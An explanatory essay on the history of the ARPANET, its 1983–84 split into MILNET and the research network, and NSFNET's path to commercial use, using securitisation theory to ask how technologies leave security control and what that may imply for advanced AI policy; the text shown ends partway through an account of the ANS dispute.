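# Why military-origin digital networks became civilian, and what that implies for advanced AI

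## What does it mean for a technology to leave security control?

The internet descends from the ARPANET, a computer network that the United States Department of Defense funded through its research agency from 1969. By 1972, according to the agency's own account (DARPA, 2025), the armed forces hoped for a mobile network that would link tanks, planes and ships by radio and satellite. Businesses around the world now routinely use the internet that grew from this work. Kende (2025), in *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*, dates the start of the modern internet to 30 April 1995. On that day the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research in the United States, shut down the network it had built for universities and laboratories, and companies took over.

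Defence and intelligence agencies built or guarded satellite navigation, fast computers and strong encryption, which civilians now use every day. Nuclear weapons have not moved into civilian hands. A common explanation for the difference is that some technologies became worth more to business than to the armed forces, so the state let go of them. Testing that explanation first requires a definition of "let go".

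### The technology and its two markets

The ARPANET and the internet both use packet switching. A traditional telephone network reserves a circuit for the whole of each call, including the silences, whereas a packet network lets many senders share the same lines. The sending computer cuts a message into small blocks and gives each a header with its destination and its place in the sequence. Switches at the network's junctions read the header and pass the block along, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back in order. If a block arrives damaged, the sender repeats only that block. Switches also reduce the number of lines needed. *UK role in Packet Switching*, from NPL, the British government laboratory where Donald Davies developed the idea in the 1960s, gives the example of six computers, which need 15 private lines if each is joined directly to every other but only six if they all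 connect to a switch. By the same arithmetic, a hundred computers would need 4,950 direct lines or 100 switched ones. Paul Baran, who worked on the same idea at RAND, a research organisation with defence funding, liked it for a different reason. With several routes between any two points, and the switches well away from cities, messages could still get through after a heavy attack.

The same design thus offered civilians low cost and soldiers survivability. That makes packet switching a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. A footnote in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts railways, which spread everywhere and had no destructive power of their own, with nuclear technology, which has enormous destructive power and has stayed fairly secure in government hands. Both are dual-use,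 so we can infer little from the label alone about who will end up in control of a technology.

A general-purpose technology is one that improves over time and that most of the economy comes to use, such as electricity or computing. In *Digital technologies*, Guarascio and Pianta (2025) describe the same pattern in the technologies behind each long wave of growth since the industrial revolution, with prices falling fast, performance rising, and uses spreading through the economy and society. They also explain why military and civilian versions of a technology tend to diverge. Civilian producers compete for mass markets and must keep costs down, while military buyers want maximum performance and central command and care much less about cost.

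Technology can move from military to civilian use, which is called spin-off, or from civilian to military use, which is called spin-on. Armed forces buying cloud computing from firms that developed it for shops and offices is an example of spin-on. Spin-off is less dependable than its reputation suggests. Guarascio and Pianta find no general mechanism behind it, and the cases they describe had different results. In the early 1960s the armed forces bought half of all the semiconductors sold in the United States, which helped to create an industry. Yet the economist Nathan Rosenberg, whom they quote, concluded that the major inventions did not come from projects with military research money. Firms used their own money because they expected the military to be a large customer. Spin-off was less successful with computer-controlled machine tools. The US Air Force paid for their development at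 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, but the machines were so complex and expensive that much of American industry could not afford them. European and Japanese makers entered the market later and did better.

Spin-off concerns knowledge and products. It can happen while the state keeps full authority over the original technology, so even many spin-offs do not show that security control has ended. Showing that requires an account of how things come under security control and leave it.

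### Securitisation and its reverse

In international relations theory, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) treats security as a type of politics that can arise around almost any subject, rather than as a measurable quantity of danger. Scholars call the three and their colleagues the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where they worked.

Securitisation, in their sense, begins when someone with standing, usually a minister, a government or another member of the elite, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, such as a state, a nation, an industry or an ecosystem. The speaker claims that the danger justifies measures outside the normal rules, such as emergency powers, secrecy or force. This is only a "securitising move" until an audience, whether the public or other members of the elite, accepts the claim, and moves can fail. Stritzel (2007)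 quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that emphasises this acceptance, requiring the speech to build a shared understanding within a political community. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, uses road traffic to show that a greater danger is not necessarily treated as a security issue. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but only terrorism has brought mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

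The idea predates the 1998 book. In the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a bet or a promise, where saying the words performs the act. A state representative who says it claims "a special right" to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver recognised the temptation for those in power, who can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it.

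Desecuritisation moves an issue "out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary political bargaining. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, sorted the published cases into four forms.

Hansen's "change through stabilisation" is modelled on détente, the easing of relations between the Cold War blocs. The parties stop speaking of an issue as a threat, though the larger conflict remains. Wæver first worked on the subject in the 1980s because he wanted East European dissidents to be able to change their societies without provoking a security response from their rulers. Such a settlement has to be maintained. Hansen suggests that the question of Hungarian minorities in central Europe may have receded this way, but points to the tension between Hungary and Slovakia in 2011, after Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad.

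In "replacement", one issue leaves the security agenda while another enters it. For example, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran relaxed as northern Iraq became a security concern. Some theorists think a new issue must always replace the old one, because a political community needs an enemy to define itself; Hansen leaves that open. "Rearticulation" is more fundamental because a political solution removes the grievance or danger itself. Hansen's examples are Mikhail Gorbachev's 1987 initiative to take non-military Arctic questions off the Soviet security agenda, and the Danish-German border, where a 1920 referendum and later minority policies settled a dispute that had led to two wars.

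The remaining form, "silencing", is the least attractive. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, international agencies and their local partners described female soldiers as victims and camp followers. The women were no longer discussed as a security issue, so they couldn't get the money that helped male fighters return to civilian life.

None of these cases involves a machine, but the four forms distinguish outcomes that a phrase like "the technology went civilian" lumps together. A government may release a network while its rivalry with other states continues, so it still has a reason to take the network back. It may release one component and begin to guard another. It may find that the danger has gone. Or officials may stop discussing the subject without anyone having made a decision.

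### Five signs of security control

Securitisation theory is difficult to apply to technology because it was designed for political issues, which begin in ordinary debate before somebody moves them out of it. The ARPANET started inside a defence budget, so no minister had to persuade an audience that computer networking threatened the nation's survival. Hansen allows for securitisations so established in institutions that nobody needs to justify them aloud any more, but concedes that the Copenhagen School offers no method for finding them.

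A technology's exit from security control is even harder to observe than its entry. As Hansen points out, nobody can desecuritise an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat, because the declaration keeps the language of threat in use. An exit therefore has no founding speech that a historian could date. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 speech acts to trace how AI became a security issue in the United States. This is a sensible way to study an entry, but an exit is better studied through what officials do. Later scholars have already moved in that direction. *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, describes work on border fences, shared databases and specialist agencies, all of which can put security measures into effect without any speech.

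In the Copenhagen School's account, a desecuritised issue moves into public debate. A technology may instead move into the market, perhaps with no more public debate than before. So desecuritisation of a technology has to mean a return to ordinary politics, administration *or trade*.

Without firmer criteria, the meaning of "securitised" shifts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published in March 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht called securitisation a "fuzzy term" for technology and treated it as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end and computers and the internet near the other. A year later, in *Locked Down*, he listed supercomputers alongside tanks and missiles as technologies that states had locked down. Both placements are defensible, since laptops and supercomputers are subject to different rules, but the word "securitised" does not identify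 those differences.

Five signs can show whether a technology has left security control. They are a working measure, not part of the Copenhagen School's theory. Each leaves traces in budgets, contracts, access rules, secrecy orders or export lists.

| Sign | Under security control | Outside security control |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A defence or intelligence budget | Customers, investors or a civilian agency |
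| Who owns and runs it | The armed forces, an intelligence agency, or a contractor under their orders | Companies, universities or civilian offices |
| Who may use it | People whom a security authority approves | Anyone who can connect or pay |
| What may be published | Only what a security authority clears | Whatever researchers and firms choose |
| What may be exported | Only what the government licenses | Ordinary goods and services, sold like any others |

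Government involvement alone does not count as security control. When the National Science Foundation paid for a network, the money still came from the state, but not from a defence agency. Ordinary safety rules, taxes and competition law do not count either. A technology can be free on one sign and controlled on another, so the signs have no fixed weights and there is no total score. Anthropic, a private American company, built the AI model Fable 5 and ran it as a commercial product. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* records that the US government issued a directive on national security grounds three days after the model's launch in 2026. Leicht describes the result as export controls so sweeping that the model left the market until the company had satisfied officials about its safeguards. The model stayed privately owned throughout, but its use and export were restricted.

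Whether a technology has left security control also depends on which part of it one means. Packet switching as a method is free of that control by all five signs, but the US government runs two classified networks, SIPRNET and JWICS, that are not free of it by any of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes these networks as physically and logically separate from the commercial internet.

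### The claim under test

With these terms, the commercial explanation becomes a claim in two parts:

1. The value of the technology's civilian uses grew until it exceeded the value of its military uses.
2. This growth caused security control to loosen, on one or more of the five signs.

In a 2025 essay, Leicht argued that computers, phones and the internet all matter greatly to the state but have mostly stayed in private hands because "the benefits of a market-based order have prevailed". He mentioned this in passing as a precedent for AI and did not examine the history.

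The statement about value is easier to support. Guarascio and Pianta cite figures showing that the military share of American semiconductor sales fell from half in the early 1960s to 10 per cent in 1981. Sales are an imperfect measure, since a few chips in a missile may matter more to a government than millions in calculators, but the shift towards civilian buyers is clear.

A falling military share does not show that any official relaxed any rule because of it. The large civilian market may instead be a result of release, since customers cannot buy what the rules forbid them to use. Or something else may have loosened control while the market was growing. Leicht's own later essay contains a rival explanation of this kind. He writes that on the few occasions when modern states failed to lock a technology down, the technology itself was too hard to contain, and his example is the long American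 dispute over encryption.

The two explanations lead to different expectations. If control loosens because a technology is commercially valuable, it should loosen after a large civilian market has appeared or come clearly into view, and officials should give that market as a reason. If control loosens because a technology is hard to contain, then regardless of how much the technology earns, control should fail where it is easy to copy and hold where it depends on rare materials or a few large installations.

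## Why did the Pentagon build an open network and then separate its own part from it?

The ARPANET was open in that anyone could read how it worked. Its builders published its designs and its protocols, the rules that computers follow when they exchange data. But the Department of Defense paid for the network and controlled its operation, and only organisations it approved could join. Peter Denning, a computer scientist who helped to set up a separate network for university departments outside the ARPANET, recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019): "It was closed. You couldn't get in."

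How much the armed forces needed the network matters for the commercial explanation. Weak pressure might have been enough to make them give it up if they had little use for it, but not if they depended on it.

### Nuclear war, shared computers and counterinsurgency

Popular accounts start with the nuclear threat. American Heritage traces the internet partly to preparations for the aftermath of a nuclear war, and CFR Education's *Cyberspace and Cybersecurity*, a teaching resource, traces it to Washington's fear that its telephone lines were exposed. Both accounts owe something to Paul Baran's work at RAND. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), his study of command after a nuclear attack, Baran accepted that no engineer could guarantee the survival of any particular station, but argued that with enough stations and links, an enemy would have to destroy every station to silence the network.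 The Conversation's *How the internet was born* quotes his conclusion that "highly survivable system structures can be built even in the thermonuclear era".

RAND published this work openly, although it concerned the command of nuclear forces. Baran later explained the decision by arguing that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union also had a command system that could survive an attack, since a government that expects its orders to get through has less reason to fire early.

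Donald Davies, who worked at a civilian laboratory, independently arrived at a very similar design without such a war in mind. He wanted people at terminals to get quick answers from distant computers. He also introduced the word "packet" for what Baran had called "message blocks". Classifying Baran's reports would have kept the idea secret only until Davies published his own design.

The people who commissioned the ARPANET wanted it for a more ordinary purpose, which was to share computers. In 1966 Robert Taylor ran the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. The room next to his office held three terminals, each connected to a different ARPA-funded computer with its own login procedure and commands. Taylor proposed connecting the computers so that researchers could share expensive equipment, according to the historian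 Roy Rosenzweig's review essay *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*. His director, Charles Herzfeld, gave him a million dollars after a conversation of about twenty minutes. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell 2001) adds that the department also had a financial motive, since a network would save it from buying more and more mainframes.

ARPA used money rather than secrecy to get its way. Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, to manage the project, but Roberts was reluctant. Taylor discovered that the Pentagon supplied 51 per cent of the laboratory's funding, so he had Herzfeld telephone the laboratory's director. Roberts moved to the Pentagon and used the same method on the universities, telling them that ARPA would buy them no new computers until they had used up what the network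 offered. According to Roberts, the artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy hated the idea of strangers using their machines but changed their minds once they could copy each other's papers.

Military needs influenced the ARPANET, although Herzfeld later denied that ARPA had started it to create a command system that would survive a nuclear attack. He said the military really needed such a system, but building one was not his agency's job. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, whose popular history is among the books that Rosenzweig reviews, go further and overstate the case when they insist that the ARPANET had nothing to do with surviving war. Roberts read Baran's reports in 1967 and recalled that "suddenly I learned how to route packets". The computing office itself existed because the Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, the systems through which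 commanders receive information and issue orders. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, was mainly interested in computers that people could use interactively, but he argued sincerely that "the military really needs this".

Stephen Lukasik, who directed ARPA in the early 1970s, later said that one of the network's goals was survivable control of American nuclear forces, which seems to contradict Herzfeld. The two accounts may differ partly because the men ran ARPA at different times. An administrator in the computing office told an interviewer that in the 1960s the office gave money to good people with "no concern with relevance". From the end of that decade, the White House and Congress pressed ARPA to tie its research much more closely to military needs, so a director in 1972 had to be able to name a military purpose that could have been left vague in 1966.

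A 1982 assessment is better evidence than either man's memory because it examined what the technology could do. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1982), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, studied a proposed military network based on the ARPANET and found that a well-planned nuclear attack on 20 nodes would reduce its connectivity to about ten per cent. The Soviet Union had so many warheads that the cost of such an attack would be "almost trivial". Adding nodes would give useful protection against sabotage or conventional bombing, but not against the nuclear war Baran had studied. Engineers had adopted his method without building the very large, dispersed network his argument required.

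A rival account, in Yasha Levine's book *Surveillance Valley*, traces the ARPANET to counterinsurgency research that ARPA carried out during the Vietnam War, when the agency wanted computers to help collect and analyse information about hostile populations. A stronger version holds that intelligence agencies tested the network by using it against suspected Communists. Intelligence agencies did want interactive computers, and ARPA did work on counterinsurgency. The case for the testing claim, however, relies heavily on programmes that ran at the same time, and on reading gaps in the record as signs of concealment. The early network was also an unlikely operational weapon. Its first four nodes were at three universities and a research institute, and in autumn 1971 it carried barely 2 per cent of the traffic it could handle. Officials may later have sent intelligence files over it, but that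 would not explain why ARPA built it.

The evidence best supports the view that a military agency built the network as a research tool, justified it by the military's general need for better computing, and did not at first use it for military operations.

### How the network moved deeper into the military

ARPA did not want to keep the ARPANET. In an interview for DARPA (2007), Lukasik said that while something stays in ARPA, "it's not doing any good". He described the pressure on the agency from 1967, when a new director arrived and found that people in the Pentagon were seriously discussing abolishing ARPA. They complained that it did good work but never passed it on to anyone who could use it.

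Roberts later said that he first tried to pass the network to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, in the early 1970s. AT&T could have expanded the network commercially and sold service back to the government. The company studied the offer but declined because it considered the technology incompatible with its own.

This episode fits poorly with the claim that growing commercial value loosened security control. ARPA was ready to give up ownership when the network had little traffic and the obvious buyer saw no business in it. The agency's reason was administrative, since it had finished an experiment and did not want to run a utility.

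In 1975, six years after the ARPANET carried its first message, ARPA transferred operation of the network to the Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which managed communications shared by the armed forces. This moved the network closer to the operational military.

By 1980 the ARPANET's new managers were worried about who was using it. In the *ARPANET Newsletter*, Major Joseph Haughney (1980) counted more than 66 nodes and estimated four or five thousand users. The network cost about $5 million a year to run, and the government had invested over $50 million in its hardware and software. Haughney wrote that informal management had worked for a small community, but that now "flexibility must be tempered with management control". He cited a case in which someone using a New York high school's computer had broken into a Canadian firm's machine through a gateway between two commercial networks.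 Anyone who knew the right telephone number could dial into some of the ARPANET's own access points, so DCA planned a login system and asked for a detailed survey of users.

Haughney also told users to choose commercial networks unless they needed to reach a computer on the ARPANET. DCA considered charging by the packet or by connection time, as companies did, but rejected the idea because of the administrative work. Officials knew that a market for data networks existed and tried to keep the ARPANET out of it.

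Haughney did not expect the armed forces to stay on the ARPANET permanently. He forecast that it would grow to about 100 nodes by 1983, when DCA would begin moving some subscribers to AUTODIN II, a purpose-built military network that Western Union was to provide under lease. If that plan had worked, the military might simply have left the ARPANET.

AUTODIN II also used packet switching, but it protected secrets with a security kernel in each switch, a core of trusted software meant to keep messages of different classifications apart. Messages were unencrypted inside the switches, so each switch needed a large, staffed and guarded building. This limited the number of sites. The system had four nodes, with eight planned, and users connected to them over long, expensive lines.

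The kernel caused most of the trouble. Its developers had to show that every instruction did what it should and that nobody had hidden a malicious one in the code. The kernel-based switches contained about 150,000 lines of source code, and each change meant certifying the software again. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting government communications, repeatedly recommended restricting classified use. The programme was meant to take two years but took four and a half to reach partial operation, in July 1981. Meanwhile, the military offices that were supposed to join became more attached to their existing private lines.

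DCA then organised a competition. One team improved the AUTODIN II design, and another designed a network based on the ARPANET and a related military system. A separate team compared the two designs and chose the ARPANET approach in February 1982, and the Defense Science Board's task force agreed. On 2 April the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered DCA to cancel AUTODIN II and build a Defense Data Network from ARPANET technology.

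The task force gave much weight to the maturity of the ARPANET's technology. Engineers had tested and improved its software for years on a large working network. The government owned the equipment and could change it without renegotiating a lease. The switches could work unattended. Programmers had already connected many kinds of computer to the ARPANET, and universities had trained people to use it. The task force counted all of this in the ARPANET's favour, so the Pentagon benefited from the network's openness to researchers when it chose the technology for its own use.

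The ARPANET design also differed in placing security at the edges of the network, using end-to-end encryption. A device at the sender's end scrambles the data and only a matching device at the receiver's end can unscramble it, so the switches in between never handle readable secrets. The task force wrote that this tends to "decouple security from almost all other issues". The decoupling was incomplete, because the NSA still wanted people with security clearance to rewrite parts of the switch software. But the Pentagon could now build a protected network from widely known technology, as long as it controlled the encryption devices.

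### How DCA split the network

DCA needed a common way to connect separate networks before it could divide the ARPANET without cutting its users off from each other. DARPA-funded researchers had produced four different packet-switching technologies by 1973, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020). Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed what became TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses, so that computers on these different networks could communicate. The Pentagon required TCP/IP on all its data networks, and the ARPANET switched to it in January 1983.

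Almost three months later, Colonel Heidi Heiden (1983), who managed the Defense Data Network for DCA, announced the separation in *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*. His letter of 30 March created MILNET, which was to carry unclassified military communications, though some later accounts wrongly call it a classified network. Classified traffic went over separate systems. In *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, a mailing-list discussion of Levine's book, one contributor recalls that three classified networks were set up alongside MILNET.

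Sources date the split differently because DCA carried it out in stages.

| Date | What DCA did |
|---|---|
| 4 April 1983 | Established MILNET on paper, still fully integrated with the ARPANET |
| 4 October 1983 | Separated the two networks in software |
| September 1984 | Finished separating the lines and switches |

The official handbook, *ARPANET Information Brochure* (Dennett, Feinler and Perillo, 1985), dates the administrative split to 1983 and the completion of the physical split to September 1984. *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet* (Perry, Blumenthal and Hinden, 1988) gives 1984 in its abstract, which fits the physical split. DCA had hoped to finish in the first quarter of that year, but telephone companies could take more than a year to deliver new circuits.

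The October stage used a feature that the network's switches already had. According to the Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983), DCA assigned every computer to a "community of interest". The switches then let computers within a community communicate freely and blocked direct traffic between communities. MILNET became network 26 and the ARPANET remained network 10. NetForecast's *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone and Our Founder Was There!* (2023) recounts that Heiden typed a command at noon in the control room in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that over the next few minutes he and the engineers watched switches move from the ARPANET's column on the screen to others. Of 113 nodes, 68 went to MILNET and 45 stayed on the ARPANET.

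Gateways called mail bridges joined the two halves. Electronic mail passed through them without restriction, but other services, such as copying files or logging in to a distant computer, required permission for each pair of machines. DCA planned four bridges but installed five, and gave each computer a default bridge to balance the load. The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 28* (1983) shows how cautious the managers were about disruption. They scheduled two full-day rehearsals before the split and postponed the bridges' access filters until February 1984. A military computer centre that wanted more isolation could ask to join a closed group, which would exchange only mail with the outside.

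For most people the change was only a nuisance. Someone who used to type "1/22" to reach one computer might now reach a different one, because the same short address existed on both networks. The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 29* (1983) advised users to learn the longer form of address and to dial in to the same network as the computer they wanted. Only centres with incomplete TCP/IP software were cut off, and DCA allowed them no exemptions.

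Heiden's letter gave two reasons for the split. DCA wanted to protect military computers better while giving them reliable service, and it wanted to return the ARPANET to "its original purpose as a small experimental research network". These aims fit together because researchers need a network on which they can try new protocols, some of which will fail, while an army supply office needs one that works every day. The historian Bradley Fidler, in an interview with Xconomy, emphasises protection, saying that the military had come to see the network's growing size as a security risk. Neither reason concerned a civilian market. DCA was moving its own users off a shared network, and it did not present this as a release to civilian use.

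### Why the civilian side had so little security

The ARPANET had few protections against eavesdroppers or impostors, and the internet inherited that weakness. The usual explanation is that the ARPANET's early users trusted one another. David Walden, one of the engineers who built the switches, remembered that if anyone had misbehaved, "somebody would have been fired". Some users also valued anonymity. Denning recalled that at a 1972 meeting at the University of Colorado, most people in the room opposed a proposal to let computers identify who was contacting them.

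Fidler considers this explanation true but incomplete, because the Pentagon was developing network security throughout the period. Work on an encryption system for packet networks began in 1973, and the system was operating by 1976. It was intended for defence and intelligence agencies, which had no use for an insecure network. In *Cybersecurity governance* (2017), Fidler argues that the Pentagon researched and managed network security separately from the networks themselves, and restricted the security technology to military networks. He therefore describes the early internet's lack of security as "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise".

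Later historians also had trouble seeing the separation. The newsletter Keyed In quotes Fidler and Quinn DuPont as observing that historians who wrote about computer networks usually left out cryptography, while those who wrote about cryptography paid little attention to networks. DARPA's account still lists "secure communications" among the ARPANET's original goals. If that means protection from eavesdropping, it is hard to reconcile with the network's lack of general encryption for its users.

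The Defense Science Board's report supports Fidler's argument, but it also shows that open and closed networking, though they differed in technology and permitted users, were not neatly divided between two groups of officials. The encryption devices it discusses were meant for the Defense Data Network, and the NSA was developing the most advanced one, BLACKER. But ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, belonged to the consortium that developed a simpler device, so the agency that paid for open networking also worked on the closed security programme.

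The report also shows how much influence the NSA had. The agency judged the risks of a network that it would not have to operate, and the task force thought its reviews dominated decisions more than they should, partly because "it's hard to vote against security". Putting the same protections on the research network would have required these reviews, as well as cleared programmers and controlled hardware. This makes it plausible that leaving security out was, in Fidler's word, a "compromise" that let universities experiment freely. It does not show that anyone meant to make civilian users vulnerable. Fidler told Xconomy that the timing never allowed the classified advances to influence the design of the civilian internet. The agencies' effort to keep such technology to themselves was a separate struggle, which they later lost over encryption.

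### What the military kept and what it could afford to leave

After September 1984 the armed forces had their own switches and lines for everyday traffic and separate networks for secrets. They controlled the bridges to the research network and had encryption that its users lacked. An intruder or a careless student on the ARPANET could still cause trouble, since mail still passed between the networks and some military computers were allowed fuller connections. But the Pentagon no longer had to secure the whole research network to protect its own work. Opening that network to new research users, or letting a civilian one grow beside it, would do the military little harm.

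Spending figures support the same conclusion. In 1990, Department of Defense auditors estimated that the Defense Data Network programme would cost $1.039 billion over the fiscal years 1982 to 1992. That averages more than $90 million a year, whereas Haughney put the cost of running the whole ARPANET in 1980 at $5 million. The figures cover different periods and kinds of cost, so the comparison is rough, but the department clearly gave priority to its military networks. The auditors also found that 81 per cent of the Pentagon computers that needed data communications were not connected to the unclassified network. Years after the split, officials were still struggling to get their own people to join MILNET and had little reason to want a smaller network for researchers.

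This suggests that the original network became dispensable once the armed forces had a version that suited them better. That explanation does not depend on commercial value or on how easily people could copy the technology. It fits the reasons Heiden gave and the order of events, since the separation came years before the commercial internet. It is still an inference, because Heiden wrote about protecting one network and restoring another to research, not about preparing either for civilian ownership.

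The split gave researchers more room to experiment on the ARPANET, but the Pentagon still controlled its funding, operation and access. NetForecast, whose founder was in the control room, says that the split "unshackled the research community from DoD restrictions", but the rules in force two years later were still strict. According to Dennett and colleagues, DCA still operated the network, while DARPA paid the running costs, set policy and approved the subscribers it sponsored. Users had to be doing government business or research, or supporting government computer systems. They could not use the network for private gain, advertising or recruiting, and the general public could not use it at all. A new site that needed telephone lines or switching equipment might wait more than a year for a connection.

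By 1988, the ARPANET had become one old and fairly small part of a system that could work without it. Perry and colleagues described that system as a DARPA-sponsored internet of more than 330 networks, with tens of thousands of computers. Many machines that had once been the ARPANET's end points now served as gateways to campus and regional networks, and to NSFNET, the civilian research backbone. MILNET was still growing, and its managers expected it to pass 250 nodes within a year.

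According to DARPA's history, the ARPANET ended in 1989 and was formally decommissioned in 1990. The Pentagon closed the network itself rather than selling it or transferring it to a civilian owner. By then, researchers could use the same protocols on networks that the Pentagon did not run.

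## How did a government research network become a commercial one?

The network that companies replaced in 1995 was a National Science Foundation (NSF) project and had never belonged to the Pentagon. The NSF began planning it in the mid-1980s, when most American academics could not use the Pentagon's ARPANET. In 1979 the country had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of the ARPANET's 61 sites were at those universities, according to Kesan and Shah's 2001 law review article on the internet's privatisation, *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*.

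NSF first paid for CSNET, the network that Denning helped to set up for excluded departments. The grant required CSNET to become self-supporting, which it did by charging industrial laboratories $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less. In 1985 NSF also gave DARPA $4 million to connect 40 colleges and universities to the ARPANET, but the Defense Communications Agency took until 1990 to finish the work. By then DARPA was closing the ARPANET, and technicians removed some of the equipment in the same week they installed it. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, recalls this in Frazer's *NSFNET*, the final report of Merit, the consortium of Michigan universities that managed NSF's network. The report celebrates Merit's own project, so it is more reliable on figures and motives than on the complaints of Merit's competitors.

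### A backbone, regional networks and campuses

NSF was paying for five supercomputer centres, and researchers elsewhere needed to connect to them. Dennis Jennings, who came from University College Dublin in 1985 to lead the project, decided that the network should carry all kinds of academic traffic. He also chose TCP/IP because no company owned it. The Pentagon already required TCP/IP on its own networks.

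The NSFNET had three layers. Each university ran a campus network. Regional networks, such as NYSERNet in New York State, connected the campuses in their areas, and a national backbone of long-distance lines linked the regional networks. A file sent from a laboratory in Houston to one in Ithaca went from the campus network to its regional network, across the backbone, and through a second regional network to the other campus.

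NSF paid for the backbone but gave regional and campus networks only partial or temporary help. A campus grant ran out after two years, and the university then had to find between $20,000 and $50,000 for a high-speed connection. Wolff said NSF could manage a backbone itself and would "let the regionals connect everybody else". This arrangement spread the cost but left dozens of organisations looking for paying customers.

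The first backbone opened in 1986 with six sites and ran at 56 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem. By mid-1987 it was overloaded, and NSF invited bids for a replacement. NSF rejected three of the six proposals on technical grounds. The remaining bids were for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. The lowest came from Merit, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Their proposal did not have the best technical rating, but IBM offered $10 million in equipment and services, MCI offered a $5 million discount on its lines, and the State of Michigan added $5 million.

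IBM and MCI both expected to gain from the work. IBM's large computers performed poorly on the TCP/IP networks that researchers used, and its engineers wanted to learn how to fix that. MCI was known for carrying telephone calls and wanted a reputation in data, a market that had grown since the government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. By 1987, then, at least two large firms thought computer networking would be worth money. But they were investing in a civilian network, and the Pentagon had begun moving its own users onto MILNET four years earlier.

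Merit opened the new backbone in July 1988 with 13 sites and had expanded it to 16 by late 1991. Its lines were then about 800 times as fast as those of 1986. Frazer's figures show how quickly its use grew:

| Date | Speed, in megabits per second | Connected networks | Packets a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | 1.5 | 170 to 217 | 152 million |
| September 1992 | 45 | Over 6,000 | 19 billion |
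| April 1995 | 45 | 50,766 | Over 86 billion at the peak |

Frazer gives two counts for 1988, but the difference between them is small compared with the later growth. By April 1995 about 44 per cent of the connected networks were outside the United States, in 92 other countries.

Taxpayers paid for much of the system before most of its commercial customers arrived. NSF spent $57.9 million on Merit's backbone over seven and a half years. Kesan and Shah put the cost of the whole NSFNET programme at more than $200 million and say that other public bodies, including state governments and state universities, probably spent over $2 billion more on networking.

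### A ban that created customers

NSF's job was to support research and education, so it restricted what the backbone could carry. Partan (1992), in *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, circulated NSF's acceptable use policy on a mailing list. Under the policy, the backbone was there to support "open research and education in and among US research and instructional institutions". Company laboratories could also use it for open scholarly work, but use for other purposes was "not acceptable".

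The detailed rules allowed a company to announce a new product for research or teaching but not to advertise it. They prohibited paid consulting, running campus shops, selling tickets to sports events and "extensive use for private or personal business". Whether a message was allowed depended on its purpose as well as its sender. Kesan and Shah give the example of Lexis, a commercial legal database, which could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's lawyers.

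The National Science Foundation's 1988 draft policy referred to "scientific research and other scholarly activities". Its *NSFNET Acceptable Use Policy* (1990) replaced this with support for "research and education in and among academic institutions", which allowed teaching but still excluded ordinary business.

These rules covered only the backbone. A regional network could sign up any company, as long as the company's business traffic did not cross NSF's lines. Ellen Hoffman, who worked at Merit, illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical Michigan network that served 30 universities and that the Ford Motor Company wanted to join. The network could hardly build "a whole new Internet for Ford", but without a private backbone it could not carry Ford's orders to a supplier in another state.

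The ban thus helped create a private industry, because it produced demand for long-distance lines that NSF did not own. Kesan and Shah say that NSF understood the ban was creating this demand. NSF was also urging regional networks to find commercial customers, whose fees would help reduce costs for everyone.

Companies had been able to buy packet-switched service since 1975, when Telenet opened as a network for commercial customers whom the ARPANET's rules kept out. But Telenet was a separate network and did not connect them to the growing number of people on the internet. In 1988 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, persuaded the government to let MCI's email service connect to the federal networks as an experiment. The official reason was that researchers would benefit from being able to email more people. CompuServe and Sprint soon got similar permission.

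The next year, two founders of NYSERNet set up a company called Performance Systems International (PSI), because a non-profit network could not raise venture capital. Most of the later commercial backbone companies also grew out of regional networks that NSF had helped to start.

In February 1991, PSI and two other providers, UUNET and CERFnet, agreed to connect their networks at a shared point, the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Before this, a PSI customer could not easily send commercial traffic to a UUNET customer, because the obvious route ran over NSF's backbone. At the exchange, each company handed over traffic meant for the others' customers, and none of it came under NSF's policy. Each new member made the service more useful to every member's customers.

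### The fight over ANS

The CIX companies still could not sell commercial access to the institutions on the NSFNET, but Advanced Network and Services (ANS) could. Merit, IBM and MCI had announced this non-profit corporation in September 1990, and it would run the backbone for Merit as a subcontractor. A week before the announcement, Wolff had written to Merit agreeing that the new corporation could connect commercial users, but neither NSF nor its partners made that permission public.

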